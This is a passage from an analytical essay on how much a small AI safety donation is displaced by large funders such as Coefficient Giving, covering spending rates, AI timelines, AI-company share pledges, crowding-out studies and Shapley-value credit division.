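Good Ventures may speed up further. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate", a pace that would eventually use up their money. Coefficient Giving says Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster, and that it now defers more to that preference because it expects more money later. Neither has published a target date for spending all the money.

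Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before, potentially within the next few years. Even people whose forecasts haven't changed have less time left. If they see an even chance of transformative AI by 2030, that date was about eight years away when Cook collected his figures and is about four years away now.

Faster spending by the funder and shorter AI timelines can cancel out. A funder spends 32 percent of its money whether it spends 4 percent a year for eight years or 8 percent a year for four. Good Ventures has probably at least doubled its rate since 2025, so a donor whose timelines have halved over the same period should discount Good Ventures' savings about as much as before. A donor who expects AI in two years should discount them more.

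### Why a funder would save at all

A contributor to the EA Forum has argued that a sensible funder wouldn't accept such a loss. If Coefficient thought its last AI safety dollar would do more good in 2025 than in 2029, it should have planned to spend more in 2025 and less in 2029. It should keep moving money to better years until the last dollar does the same amount of good in each year, after allowing for the chance that AI arrives before Coefficient can spend the money. A saved dollar is then worth as much as one spent today.

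Real funders save partly because a later dollar may do more good. Their investments may grow, better projects may appear, and spending everything this year would mean paying for some poor ones. Cook's funder, however, holds back money that will never buy anything better than it could buy now, and risks losing it altogether. If enough good projects are available, it should spend everything at once.

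The objection holds for a donor who shares the funder's forecast. Suppose Coefficient sees a 20 percent chance that AI will arrive before it can use the money it has set aside for 2029. It should save a dollar only if it expects that dollar to do at least 1.25 times as much good in 2029 as today, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A donor who puts the chance at 50 percent values a saved dollar that just meets this threshold at 0.5 × 1.25, or 62.5 cents spent today. Cook says the effect occurs when the small donor has shorter timelines than the large funder or the large funder is spending too slowly. The discount therefore depends on how much the donor disagrees with Coefficient about timing, as it did when she was choosing between kinds of work.

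Cook's other strong assumption is that money is worthless once AI arrives. An older model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, assumes that if AI is friendly, donors can still spend their remaining money on good things afterwards, so they have a reason to save some. If the median date for AI is ten years away, the model's best spending rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade. If the median is 2050, the rate peaks at about 3 percent. Coefficient may already be spending faster than either rate.

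The older assumption is of little use to a donor to the monitoring team. She gave because she thinks the years before transformative AI are dangerous, and money still unspent when the world is safe and wealthy can't make those years safer.

### The limit on staff time

Coefficient may also save money because its staff, whose time is its main constraint, can't find good grants fast enough. A commenter on the older model guessed that Coefficient decided how much to save based on whether it could find good projects, and gave little weight to timelines. If so, $10,000 that the donor's gift frees in 2027 may not pay for another project that year, because no grantmaker has time to look for one.

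Coefficient Giving has tried to increase the number of grants each grantmaker makes. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It is also making bigger grants, and most of its grants above $20 million for AI safety, biosecurity and similar risks date from 2026. In March Berger planned to hire about 70 people during the year, though Coefficient competes for some candidates with AI companies that could pay them millions of dollars.

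The shortage also affects where freed money goes. Enlarging an existing grant takes little staff time. Giving to GiveWell takes even less, and Coefficient Giving lists this as one reason it chose GiveWell when it wanted to spend more quickly. The freed $10,000 is therefore more likely to be saved, added to an existing grant or spent on global health than spent on a new AI safety project, so a donor who cares only about AI safety should value the release mix less.

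The contributor who expected funders to equalize returns also said that a funder short of staff should spend more on its own team until the last dollar it spends on hiring does as much good as the last dollar it grants. That is sound advice, but Coefficient can't follow it quickly, because new grantmakers have to learn the field and some of the people it wants to hire already do safety work that they consider just as useful.

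If the freed money goes unspent for two years until a grantmaker is available, the donor's gift loses some of its value. With the three arrival dates used above, there is a 25 percent chance that AI arrives by then. Even if it doesn't, organizations will have less time to use the money. Coefficient Giving says that resources received today are worth more than resources received in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan.

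### Gaps that expire and gaps that wait

A slow funder can make a small gift more useful when the project can't wait. Suppose the monitoring team needs its money by the end of 2027 to have the tools ready in time, and the donor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Coefficient will fund it before then. Her expected d is 0.4. In the other 60 percent of cases, Coefficient acts too late to withdraw anything, and her gift pays for work that nobody else would have funded.

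A scholarship fund can ask again next year. If Coefficient has the same 40 percent chance of filling the fund's gap each year, the chance of filling it within three years is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. The fund can use the late money for later students, so d over three years is about 0.78. As in the carryover formula, needs that expire quickly lower d and so protect a small gift.

Even when Coefficient eventually offsets the scholarship gift by spending less itself, the gift makes the money available sooner. A student might start in 2027 instead of 2028. That extra year has some value if transformative AI arrives in the mid-2030s, but very little if it arrives in 2029 or 2060.

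So far this favors the monitoring team. But the money Coefficient saves is worth more if AI arrives later, because Coefficient will have spent more of it by then, and on this point the scholarship donor does better. With f at 0.1 again, Coefficient will have spent 20 percent of its savings if AI arrives in two years and 50 percent if it arrives in five, an average of 35 percent. If AI arrives in 15 years, Coefficient will have spent all of its savings.

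The monitoring donor cares about the early cases, because those are the ones in which the tools help. In those cases, each dollar that Coefficient displaces into savings is worth 35 cents to her. The scholarship donor cares about the late case, in which it is worth a full dollar. Suppose Coefficient saves everything it withdraws, and later spends it on work that each donor values as much as her own project. The two gifts then compare like this:

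| | Monitoring team | Scholarship fund |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement rate (d) | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| Value of a saved dollar in the cases the donor cares about | $0.35 | $1.00 |
| Value of a $1 gift | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = $0.74 | 0.22 + 0.78 × 1 = $1.00 |

Coefficient displaces twice as much of the scholarship gift as of the monitoring gift, yet the scholarship donor loses nothing and the monitoring donor loses a quarter. If the monitoring team's d were also 0.78, the monitoring donor would lose half. She therefore has good reason to check whether Coefficient will reach a project in time, more so than the scholarship donor.

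Crediting the scholarship donor with a full dollar assumes that money will be as useful in the 2030s as it is now. It could be much less useful if the field has far more of it by then.

### Money from AI company shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its founders, its employees and the company itself have promised shares to charity. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is about as large as any of these pledges.

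| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares, with the company's match | $66 billion | From spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | Already giving |

The Anthropic rows use the $83 price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the dates and describes the rules that stop insiders from selling straight after the listing. Some of these rules could end sooner, depending on when Anthropic reports its results.

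The Public Benefit Fund, a company Anthropic owns, holds 5 percent of Anthropic's shares. It may receive more if the share price rises by half. Anthropic has mentioned AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of the fund, and nothing commits it to AI safety.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Many participants can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They can then put the shares into a donor-advised fund, an account where donors get a tax deduction immediately but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

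The seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their shares, but the pledges aren't legally binding, according to Anthropic's filing for the listing. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the timing and recipients are also undecided. She valued the pledges at $79 billion in October, using the price private investors had last paid. Less than a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion.

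Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI.

In a July 2026 discussion published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, with about half belonging to the foundation. His estimate of $40 billion a year assumes they spend 10 percent of that annually. That is four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, and it would be spread across every cause these donors care about. Berger called both numbers highly uncertain.

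Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thought the 10 percent might be far too high. He said rich people still give only around 1 to 1.5 percent a year despite past efforts to get them to give more, and at that rate $400 billion would produce only $4 billion to $6 billion. Berger answered that donor-advised funds pay out about 20 percent a year on average. Reich largely accepted that average but said some accounts sit untouched for a lifetime. He also thought these donors had a reason to give unusually fast, because many of them expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years. If they believe that, he said, they should spend the money while it can still do some good.

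Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If it were 5 percent, Berger's $40 billion would bring the field $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expects to commit to it in 2026. At Reich's lower rate, 5 percent would be $200 million to $300 million. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety, but he also expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organizations like his, so Coefficient may not be able to steer that money toward the gaps it considers most important.

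The prospect of this money is already changing what Coefficient Giving does. Good Ventures has cash now, while many of the new donors can't sell their shares yet. Coefficient argues that funders in its position should therefore spend early and leave more of the later funding to the new donors. Spending early raises f, so less of the money a small donor frees will stay in savings.

Money that stays in savings will do less good if the new donors arrive. If the field spends twice as much in 2029 as it does now, and returns are logarithmic as in the two-scenario model, an extra dollar that year will do half as much good as one today. The scholarship gift that kept its full value in the table above would then keep only 61% of that value (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5).

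The new donors could also pay for the scholarships themselves. A fund that Coefficient Giving turns down in 2027 might find an Anthropic employee willing to fill its gap in 2028, which makes it more likely that a small gift only saves somebody else money. But Coefficient says the expected sums are still small compared with the problems they could help solve. If so, the next dollar may not lose much of its value. Coefficient has also warned that the new money may never arrive, so a scholarship fund that turned away a small donor in 2027 because it expected richer ones could get nothing from either.

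Most of this money will come too late for the monitoring team. Even employees who want to give quickly mostly have to wait until the spring, and then somebody has to find projects to fund. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific work, told Pollard that putting charitable money to use is hard and doesn't happen automatically. If the founders start giving in January 2028, at 10 percent of their pledge a year, and transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, they will have given away a fifth of the pledge by then.

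## How much is displaced in practice

The displacement rates in the examples so far, such as 0.8 for the monitoring team, are made up. Nobody has published a measurement of d for an AI safety funder. The closest evidence comes from economic studies of crowding out, where people give less to a cause because the government pays for more of it.

### Crowding out in the laboratory

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested Warr's neutrality theorem on 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a fund that benefited the whole group. Andreoni set the payoffs so that players who cared only about their own earnings would each put in three. In some groups, two of each player's tokens went into the fund automatically, like a tax. If crowding out were complete, the taxed players would each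 add one more token, and the fund would be the same size as in the untaxed groups.

The untaxed players contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and the taxed players contributed 3.35, including the two-token tax. The tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens because players cut their voluntary giving by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5 percent of the tax. Players kept the same partners for four rounds at a time. In the fourth round, when giving more could no longer encourage those partners to give more in return, players offset 84 percent of the tax.

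Other researchers found even more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's experiment and found that crowding out was almost complete. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* reports a similar experiment, which couldn't rule out complete crowding out in two of its three comparisons.

Andreoni thought his players might feel a warm glow from giving. He also suggested that the tax reassured generous players, because it guaranteed that their partners would contribute something too. Neither feeling should sway a professional grantmaker much, so a foundation's d could well be higher than 0.7 when it knows about a gift and was going to fund the work anyway.

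### Crowding out among real charities

Real donors have often seemed much less responsive. When Andreoni ran his experiment, field studies had found that a dollar of government money reduced private gifts by only 5 to 28 cents. But field studies can miss crowding out when the same event, such as a hurricane, leads both the government and private donors to give more to the same relief charities.

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) tried to correct for such common causes. They used tax returns from 8,062 American charities, most of them in social services, and found that an extra $1,000 from the government reduced private donations by $727. Donors hardly reacted to the grants and may have given $45 more. But the charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost them $772 in donations.

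In *Crowding Oot*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) studied about 12,000 Canadian charities. In a simple comparison, a dollar of government money appeared to reduce private giving by 1 cent. After they corrected for factors that affect both government funding and private giving, the reduction was 83 to 98 cents.

This may be why reviews of the research look inconclusive. *Government support and charitable donations* reports that about two-thirds of earlier estimates show crowding out. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, which pools 637 results from 60 studies, finds almost no effect on average. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* also finds little evidence of crowding out.

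*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) used a different method and found that winning a British National Lottery grant didn't reduce a charity's other income overall. It compared winners with losers across about 5,000 applications, including charities that had only just won or lost. For some smaller charities, winning seemed to bring in more income from other sources. Most applicants wanted the money for new activities, so other funders may have had no existing grant to cut.

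Crowding out was greatest among the biggest charities, for which a typical lottery grant was less than 1 percent of annual income. For small charities, a typical grant was more than twice their annual income. A $10,000 gift to a team that needs $500,000 covers 2 percent of that amount, so it can't transform the team the way a lottery grant could transform a village charity.

### From crowding out to d

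These field studies look at how other people respond when a charity gets a large grant, but the small donor needs to know how one large funder responds to a small gift. Most individuals who give to a food bank don't know how much the government gave it that year, whereas a Coefficient grantmaker deciding on the monitoring team's grant will probably have its budget and a list of its other funders.

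In the Canadian study, professional funders (foundations and other charities) gave a charity $150 to $300 less when it received another $1,000 from the government. Andreoni and Payne attribute about half of this drop to reduced fundraising and the rest to the funders' own decisions. They also point out that the money had already been set aside for charity, so it probably went to other charities.

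This suggests that well-informed funders do withdraw money, though far less than the full amount. But the average charity in the study received only about $14,000 a year from foundations and other charities, compared with $88,000 from the government, so many of these funders had little or nothing to withdraw. Coefficient, by contrast, might be paying for most of the monitoring team's work, and could easily offset a $10,000 gift in full.

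The findings on fundraising apply more directly to the donor. Suppose the team's director plans to keep applying for money until she has raised $500,000. With the donor's $10,000, she reaches that total sooner and skips her last application, which would have brought in $10,000 from another foundation. The team ends up with the same amount of money even though no funder responded to the gift, but the director has more time for her other work.

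GiveWell doesn't have measurements of d either, but it builds estimates of displacement into its models, as it did for the malaria drug program. If p is the probability that another funder would otherwise pay, and v is the value of the freed money as a share of the original gift's value, the gift loses

p × (1 − v)

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the Global Fund would otherwise have paid, and that money freed there is worth 0.14 times as much as money spent on the gift's purpose, which is GiveWell's value for v. The gift would then lose 0.3 × (1 − 0.14), or about 26 percent of its value. GiveWell's analysts choose such probabilities by judgment, based on what they know about other funders' plans.

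No AI safety funder has published comparable figures, but a researcher could try to measure d using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluation records. They could identify groups that narrowly got or narrowly missed a grant, then compare how much Coefficient gave them afterwards. This would show only how Coefficient responds to the Fund's grants, which are usually much bigger than $10,000.

### Projects the large funder won't support

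Even without measurements, a donor can look for projects where Coefficient has little or no money to withdraw. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* (2024), a post by an employee of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), argues that small gifts can avoid displacement if they go to work that large funders have decided against or can't assess in time, work whose funding the law limits, or work that would suffer from depending too much on large funders.

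The author worked on AI governance grants but was writing in a personal capacity, and several senior colleagues disagreed. The author also wrote that their team wanted to work with outside donors, especially those giving $500,000 a year or more. The post's claims still deserve weight because the author could see what Open Philanthropy was turning down. One Open Philanthropy employee wrote that they were saving for a five-figure donation of their own because they kept finding very good projects that Open Philanthropy couldn't fund, or couldn't fund quickly enough.

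If Coefficient would never fund a project, d is zero with respect to Coefficient. This seemed true of a lot of work in the mid-2020s. Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems can have experiences, and several groups linked to the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear thinking and AI risk. A 2024 grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that groups in these areas had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funding.

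But other funders responded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, partly because Good Ventures had left so many good projects unfunded. A small donor who had funded one of those projects first might have saved the fund some money. Her d would have been zero for Good Ventures and above zero for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

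Lists of neglected projects also go out of date quickly. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* recommended Epoch AI to donors who wanted a fast, fairly safe choice. A donor who followed that advice today would give to one of Coefficient's biggest grantees.

Donors can be wrong about what a funder supports even at the time. Another Open Philanthropy employee complained in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he kept running into misconceptions about which AI projects it funded and why. A donor can check by asking the project whether it has applied to Coefficient and what happened. A recent rejection is much better evidence of a low d than a rumor that Coefficient dislikes the field.

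A rejection may also mean that the project is bad. The gift to the monitoring team was worth 1.4 per dollar at a d of 0.8, so a rejected project with a d of zero is a better gift only if she values the project itself at more than 1.4 per dollar. For that, she needs some reason to think Coefficient's grantmakers missed something.

### Political gifts

In the United States, ordinary charities can lobby only a limited amount and can't support candidates. Another type of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible. Private foundations such as Good Ventures rarely give to these groups and can't give to election campaigns.

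*Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) argues that individual donors should switch from research charities to lobbying groups. The post reports that AI companies spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. Its author was starting an advisory service for donors interested in neglected areas, and so had some interest in persuading them that such areas exist.

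The gap in spending suggests the work is neglected, but d depends on whether anyone else would have filled the gap. Coefficient gave $3 million to one such lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024. Anthropic gave $20 million to another. A third, ControlAI, only accepts gifts of $100,000 or more, so a donor with $10,000 can't give to it. One reader of the post also argued that charities doing public advocacy were as short of money as the lobbying groups, because most big funders dislike this sort of advocacy whoever does it. A donor could support one of those charities and keep her tax deduction.

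Unlike a gift to a charity, a gift to a lobbying group isn't tax-deductible. Suppose the donor earns $200,000, already itemizes her deductions, and pays 24 percent federal tax on her last dollar of income. Under a rule that took effect in 2026, she can't deduct the first $1,000 of her gifts, which is 0.5 percent of her income. A $10,000 gift to a charity saves her 24 percent of the other $9,000, so it costs her $7,840. She could give that $7,840 to a lobbying group instead. If d, the share of a gift that is displaced, is zero for the lobbying group, the group gains more than the charity would whenever the charity's d is above about 0.22.

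Gifts to candidates aren't deductible either, as a reader pointed out in a correction to Transformer, an AI publication. An individual can give a federal candidate at most $7,000 over a primary and a general election. This cap keeps d low, because a billionaire who has already given $7,000 can't give the candidate more if a small donor gives nothing. The billionaire can still pay for advertising through a super PAC, a political committee that can accept unlimited contributions, so the cap doesn't remove displacement entirely.

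Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, has estimated that the best gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as the best gifts to lobbying groups. *Stop donating to AI safety research* cites this figure without having checked it. In December 2026, a month after the midterm elections, many candidates won't need money until the 2028 campaign, and a donor who expects transformative AI in 2028 may not want to wait.

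### Watchdogs that refuse AI companies' money

Groups that test or criticize AI companies need to be independent of them. METR, which measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, is often cited as a group that couldn't accept money from the OpenAI Foundation. A donor with no ties to the industry can fund such a group without damaging its reputation.

This does little to lower d today, because Coefficient isn't an AI company and most watchdogs can take its money. It could lower d more once owners of AI company shares start giving, because a watchdog that refuses their money would still need other donors.

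Some watchdogs might also be wary of Good Ventures because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Many think tanks outside the United States are reluctant to rely on an American funder. If a group would turn down Coefficient's money, Coefficient has no grant to cut, so d is zero.

### Small, new and urgent projects

Coefficient's grantmakers can't spend a week investigating every request for $20,000. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, then asking for donations, said that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions. Coefficient's grants have since grown, so it probably still misses many small projects.

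But the Transformative AI Fund, BlueDot Impact and the grantmakers on Manifund now look for the same small projects. A gift to an unknown researcher is therefore more likely to displace one of their grants than one of Coefficient's. If the Transformative AI Fund saves $10,000 this way, it will probably give the money to another researcher whom Coefficient wouldn't have noticed.

Deciding quickly also gives a small donor some protection against displacement. One critic of the large AI safety funders wrote in 2026 that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. Coefficient can move much faster for something it already wants, as it did with Jacob Tsimerman's institute, but a researcher nobody there knows can't count on that. If she needs $10,000 next month to keep a project going between two jobs, a donor who can decide this week is unlikely to displace a larger funder's money.

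People who work in AI safety have an advantage here because they hear about such cases from colleagues, but they are also more likely to be friends with the person asking for money. One reader of *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* worried about what happens to a community when its members fund one another, and its author agreed that donors should count this heavily against a gift.

### Recipients that limit one funder's share

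A limit on one funder's share of the budget can work a little like a match, as it does for GiveWell's operating costs. If the limit is a share s, each dollar from anyone else allows the large funder to add

s / (1 − s)

With a limit of 40 percent, this is 67 cents, and with a limit of half, it is a full dollar.

The large funder adds this money only if it has reached the limit and wants to give more. Suppose the monitoring team has a $500,000 budget and won't take more than half of it from Coefficient. If Coefficient is giving $250,000 and wants to give $400,000, a $10,000 gift from someone else lets it give another $10,000. If it is giving $150,000 because that is all it thinks the team deserves, the limit has no effect.

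Such limits can't be very common. The person who recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund said that AI safety groups often got 80 percent of their money from Good Ventures. A group that says it wants more varied funding may mean it and still take all the money Coefficient offers.

### When a gift attracts more money

A small gift can also lead a large funder to give more. The donor to animal charities who worried about a large fund's other grants had given as an example Legal Impact for Chickens, a nonprofit that goes to court over the treatment of farm animals. Its founder replied that in her experience the opposite of displacement usually happened, and that the more money the group raised, the easier it became to raise more.

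She said funders seemed to like a broad base of donors, and her group sometimes boasted about its donors when it applied for grants. She had heard that certain large funders preferred groups that had already raised a minimum amount from others. She knew of one exception, a small grant her group failed to get partly because it had already raised too much. She thought larger gifts attracted by earlier ones had more than made up for the lost grant.

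This is one person's account of a young charity in another field, and she said she might not understand how funders think. A charity can't see the larger grant it might have received if a donor had stayed away, and it has a reason to tell donors that their gifts matter. Groups that lost grants because of earlier gifts may never have found out, and groups that closed can't reply.

Still, there are good reasons to think the effect exists. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that a big project with high startup costs can fail simply because no donor wants to be the only one paying. Fundraisers therefore usually collect about 30 percent of the target from a few large donors before announcing a campaign to the public. Early gifts also suggest to later donors that somebody has looked at the project and liked it.

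A $10,000 gift can reassure others about a $30,000 pilot because it covers a third of the cost. It can do little to reassure them about a team that needs $500,000, although it may still help if the donor is a respected researcher in the same field.

An early gift can also make a project's later funding gap bigger. Suppose $10,000 pays for a prototype of a monitoring tool, the prototype works, and Coefficient then gives its inventors $400,000 to develop it. Coefficient has moved $400,000 from its other marginal grants to a project that wouldn't have existed without the early gift, so the gift hasn't saved it any money.

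That is a good result only if the project is better than those other grants. If the donor thinks the project does three times as much good per dollar as they do, then by that estimate, moving Coefficient's $400,000 to it adds as much good as another $800,000 of ordinary Coefficient grants. If the project turns out to do only 0.8 times as much good per dollar, the move loses as much good as $80,000 of those grants would have done. And if the inventors would have found the first $10,000 elsewhere within a month, the donor has only made all this happen slightly sooner.

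### A worked estimate of d

The donor can now try to replace the invented 0.8 with an estimate of her own. This time, suppose she doesn't know whether Coefficient plans to fund the monitoring team. She can start with questions for the team:

- Have you applied to Coefficient, and when do you expect an answer?
- How much have other funders promised you?
- What would you do with $10,000 before Coefficient decides?
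- Would my gift lead you to ask anyone else for less?

Coefficient's staff may not have time to answer a donor with $10,000, but the team she wants to fund can ask its grantmaker there. The team can ask whether Coefficient would otherwise fill the whole funding gap, whether it would subtract her gift from its own grant, and whether it limits its share of the team's budget.

She can then multiply three numbers, each of which she has to guess from the answers.

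| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Coefficient would fill the gap in time | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that, if so, it learns of her gift before setting its grant | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of the gift it subtracts if it learns of it | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| d, rounded | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The team gains | $9,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| All short-timeline work gains | $9,250 | $7,000 | $4,000 |

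The last row assumes that Coefficient spends 25 percent of the freed money on other short-timeline projects, as in the earlier examples.

The high column fits a team that Coefficient has funded before and whose next grant it will decide on in a few weeks. The low column fits a team that has only just applied and has to pay an engineer before Coefficient is likely to answer. A team with an early-stage application might belong in the middle. None of these numbers comes from data, so another donor could reasonably pick a d 0.2 higher or lower for the same team.

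Using her earlier values of 3 per dollar for the monitoring team and 1 for Coefficient's marginal grants, her gift is worth 2.8, 2.2 or 1.4 per dollar in the low, middle and high cases. The alternative was a long-timeline project worth 1.5 per dollar with no displacement, so the monitoring team is better in the low and middle cases and slightly worse in the high one.

She can use her average d instead of choosing one column, because the value of the gift falls in a straight line as d rises. If she puts a 25 percent chance on the low case, 50 percent on the middle and 25 percent on the high, the average is 0.425, and the gift is worth 2.15 per dollar. Emailing the team a few more times would be worthwhile only if it might raise her average above 0.75, where the other project becomes better.

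Her uncertainty about the release mix matters most when d is high. Suppose between 10 and 50 percent of the freed money could go to other short-timeline projects. Short-timeline work then gains between $9,100 and $9,500 if d is 0.1, and between $2,800 and $6,000 if d is 0.8.

She could also allow for the chance that her gift attracts other money. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will lead Coefficient to give the team another $50,000, the expected addition is $5,000. That lowers d by 0.5, so the middle estimate falls from 0.4 to −0.1, and the gift is worth 3.2 per dollar. With a one-in-fifty chance, d falls only to 0.3. A hopeful guess about attracting money can outweigh everything she learned from her questions, so she should have a specific reason for it, such as a grantmaker's statement that the team needs another supporter first.

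### More than one large funder

The estimate treats Coefficient as the only funder that might respond. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that Coefficient would fill the team's gap and a 20 percent chance each for two other large funders. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them would fill it is

1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.616

or about 62 percent. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the funders read the same research and often ask one another for advice. If the other two would only fund the team when Coefficient would too, the probability stays at 40 percent. Large funders can also get in one another's way. If each assumes that another will pay, the gap stays open and a small gift does more good.

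When several funders withdraw money, each may spend it differently. Say a $10,000 gift to a team doing short-timeline work leads Coefficient to withdraw $3,000 and put 25 percent of it into other short-timeline work. A second funder, with shorter timelines, withdraws $2,000 and puts 70 percent of it into such work. Short-timeline work then gains $7,150: a net $5,000 for the team, $750 from Coefficient and $1,400 from the second funder. If Coefficient had withdrawn the whole $5,000, the gain would have been $6,250. A donor with short timelines therefore loses less when the funder she displaces shares her forecast.

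But that funder's money may displace somebody else's in turn. Suppose her gift saves the second funder $2,000, which that funder then gives to another monitoring team whose funding gap Coefficient was about to fill. Coefficient now gives that team $2,000 less and spends the money on scholarships. The donor and the second funder both chose short-timeline work, but the extra $2,000 has gone to long-timeline work.

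Which funder's grant shrinks also depends on the order in which the funders decide. If the other funder makes its grant in March and Coefficient covers the remaining gap in June, a gift in April can reduce only Coefficient's grant. If Coefficient decides first and the other funder covers the gap, the same gift reduces the other funder's grant. The donor should ask the team which funder it expects to hear from last before she uses a forecast to work out where her money will go.

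## Whether a donor should count displacement

The donor can use an estimate of d to judge how much difference her gift makes to a project. Some writers on charity think judging a gift this way gives her too little credit.

Suppose a two-person project needs $10,000. The donor and Coefficient are each willing to cover whatever the other doesn't, and they end up paying $5,000 each. If either had stayed away, the other would have paid the whole amount. Under the counterfactual test, a funder gets credit for the difference it made to the project, so neither gets any credit, even though together they paid the full $10,000.

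### Dividing the credit

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz each worked it out, so the world would still have had calculus if one of them had not, and neither gets any credit under the counterfactual test.

He prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory named after Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time. Credit each with whatever their arrival adds, then average over every possible order of arrival. For two funders, this comes to

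½ × (what she achieves alone) + ½ × (what both achieve − what the other achieves alone)

Suppose the project is worth 100 units. Whichever funder arrives first, the donor or Coefficient, secures all 100, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each contributes 50.

Now suppose the project needs $20,000 and neither funder will give more than $10,000. The second gift adds the full 100 because the first achieves nothing alone, so each funder again averages 50 across the two possible orders of giving.

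| | Either would pay alone | The project needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit for each | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | 200 |
| Shapley value for each | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of the two | 100 | 100 |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, people who never add anything get none, and credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each.

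Sempere also thinks using Shapley values leads to better choices. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The joint project fails without either of them, so each gets credit for 15 units under the counterfactual test, compared with 10 for a separate project. If both choose the project that gives them more credit, they produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Each has a Shapley value of 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so choosing by Shapley value leads them to fund the separate projects.

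*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* similarly criticizes donors who claim to have saved a life for $5,000 by buying bednets. Their claim leaves out the health officials who collected the malaria data, the local partners who handed out the nets, whoever paid for the distribution, and the families who had to use the nets.

Counterfactual credits can add up to more than the total without contradiction. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* uses the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges in the majority are each fully responsible for the win, because it wouldn't have happened without all three.

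*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes a more practical objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 toward the joint project. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or fund a separate project and produce 10. If she goes by her Shapley values, she picks the separate project and leaves the world 5 units worse off. Ord suggested treating people who have already made up their minds as part of the background.

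Sempere answered that this invites manipulation, since anyone could steer Ord's money toward a pet charity by committing to it first. He traced the disagreement to a question in decision theory about whether a person should take account only of people she can still influence. A donor with $10,000 needn't worry much about such manipulation, because Coefficient doesn't choose its grants to steer her money. She can take Coefficient's rule for responding to gifts as given, but not the size of its grant, since that may depend on what she does.

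Shapley values also depend on who counts as one contributor. If Good Ventures and Coefficient's staff count as two, because a grant needs both, the donor's credit rises from 50 to about 67 in the first column of the table and falls to about 33 in the second, even though the project is the same. Sempere lists this among the method's weaknesses, along with how much credit freeloaders get. Someone who only phones a friend about a project can get as much credit as the friend who pays for it and does all the work.

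### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued against a simpler way of dividing credit, the "share-of-the-total view". On this view, each member of a group that does some good has done an equal share of it.

In his first example, floodwater threatens a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten others somewhere else. If she joins the mine rescue, her share is 20 lives, more than the ten she could save elsewhere. So the view implies that she should join, even though the other four can save the miners without her and the ten others will die.

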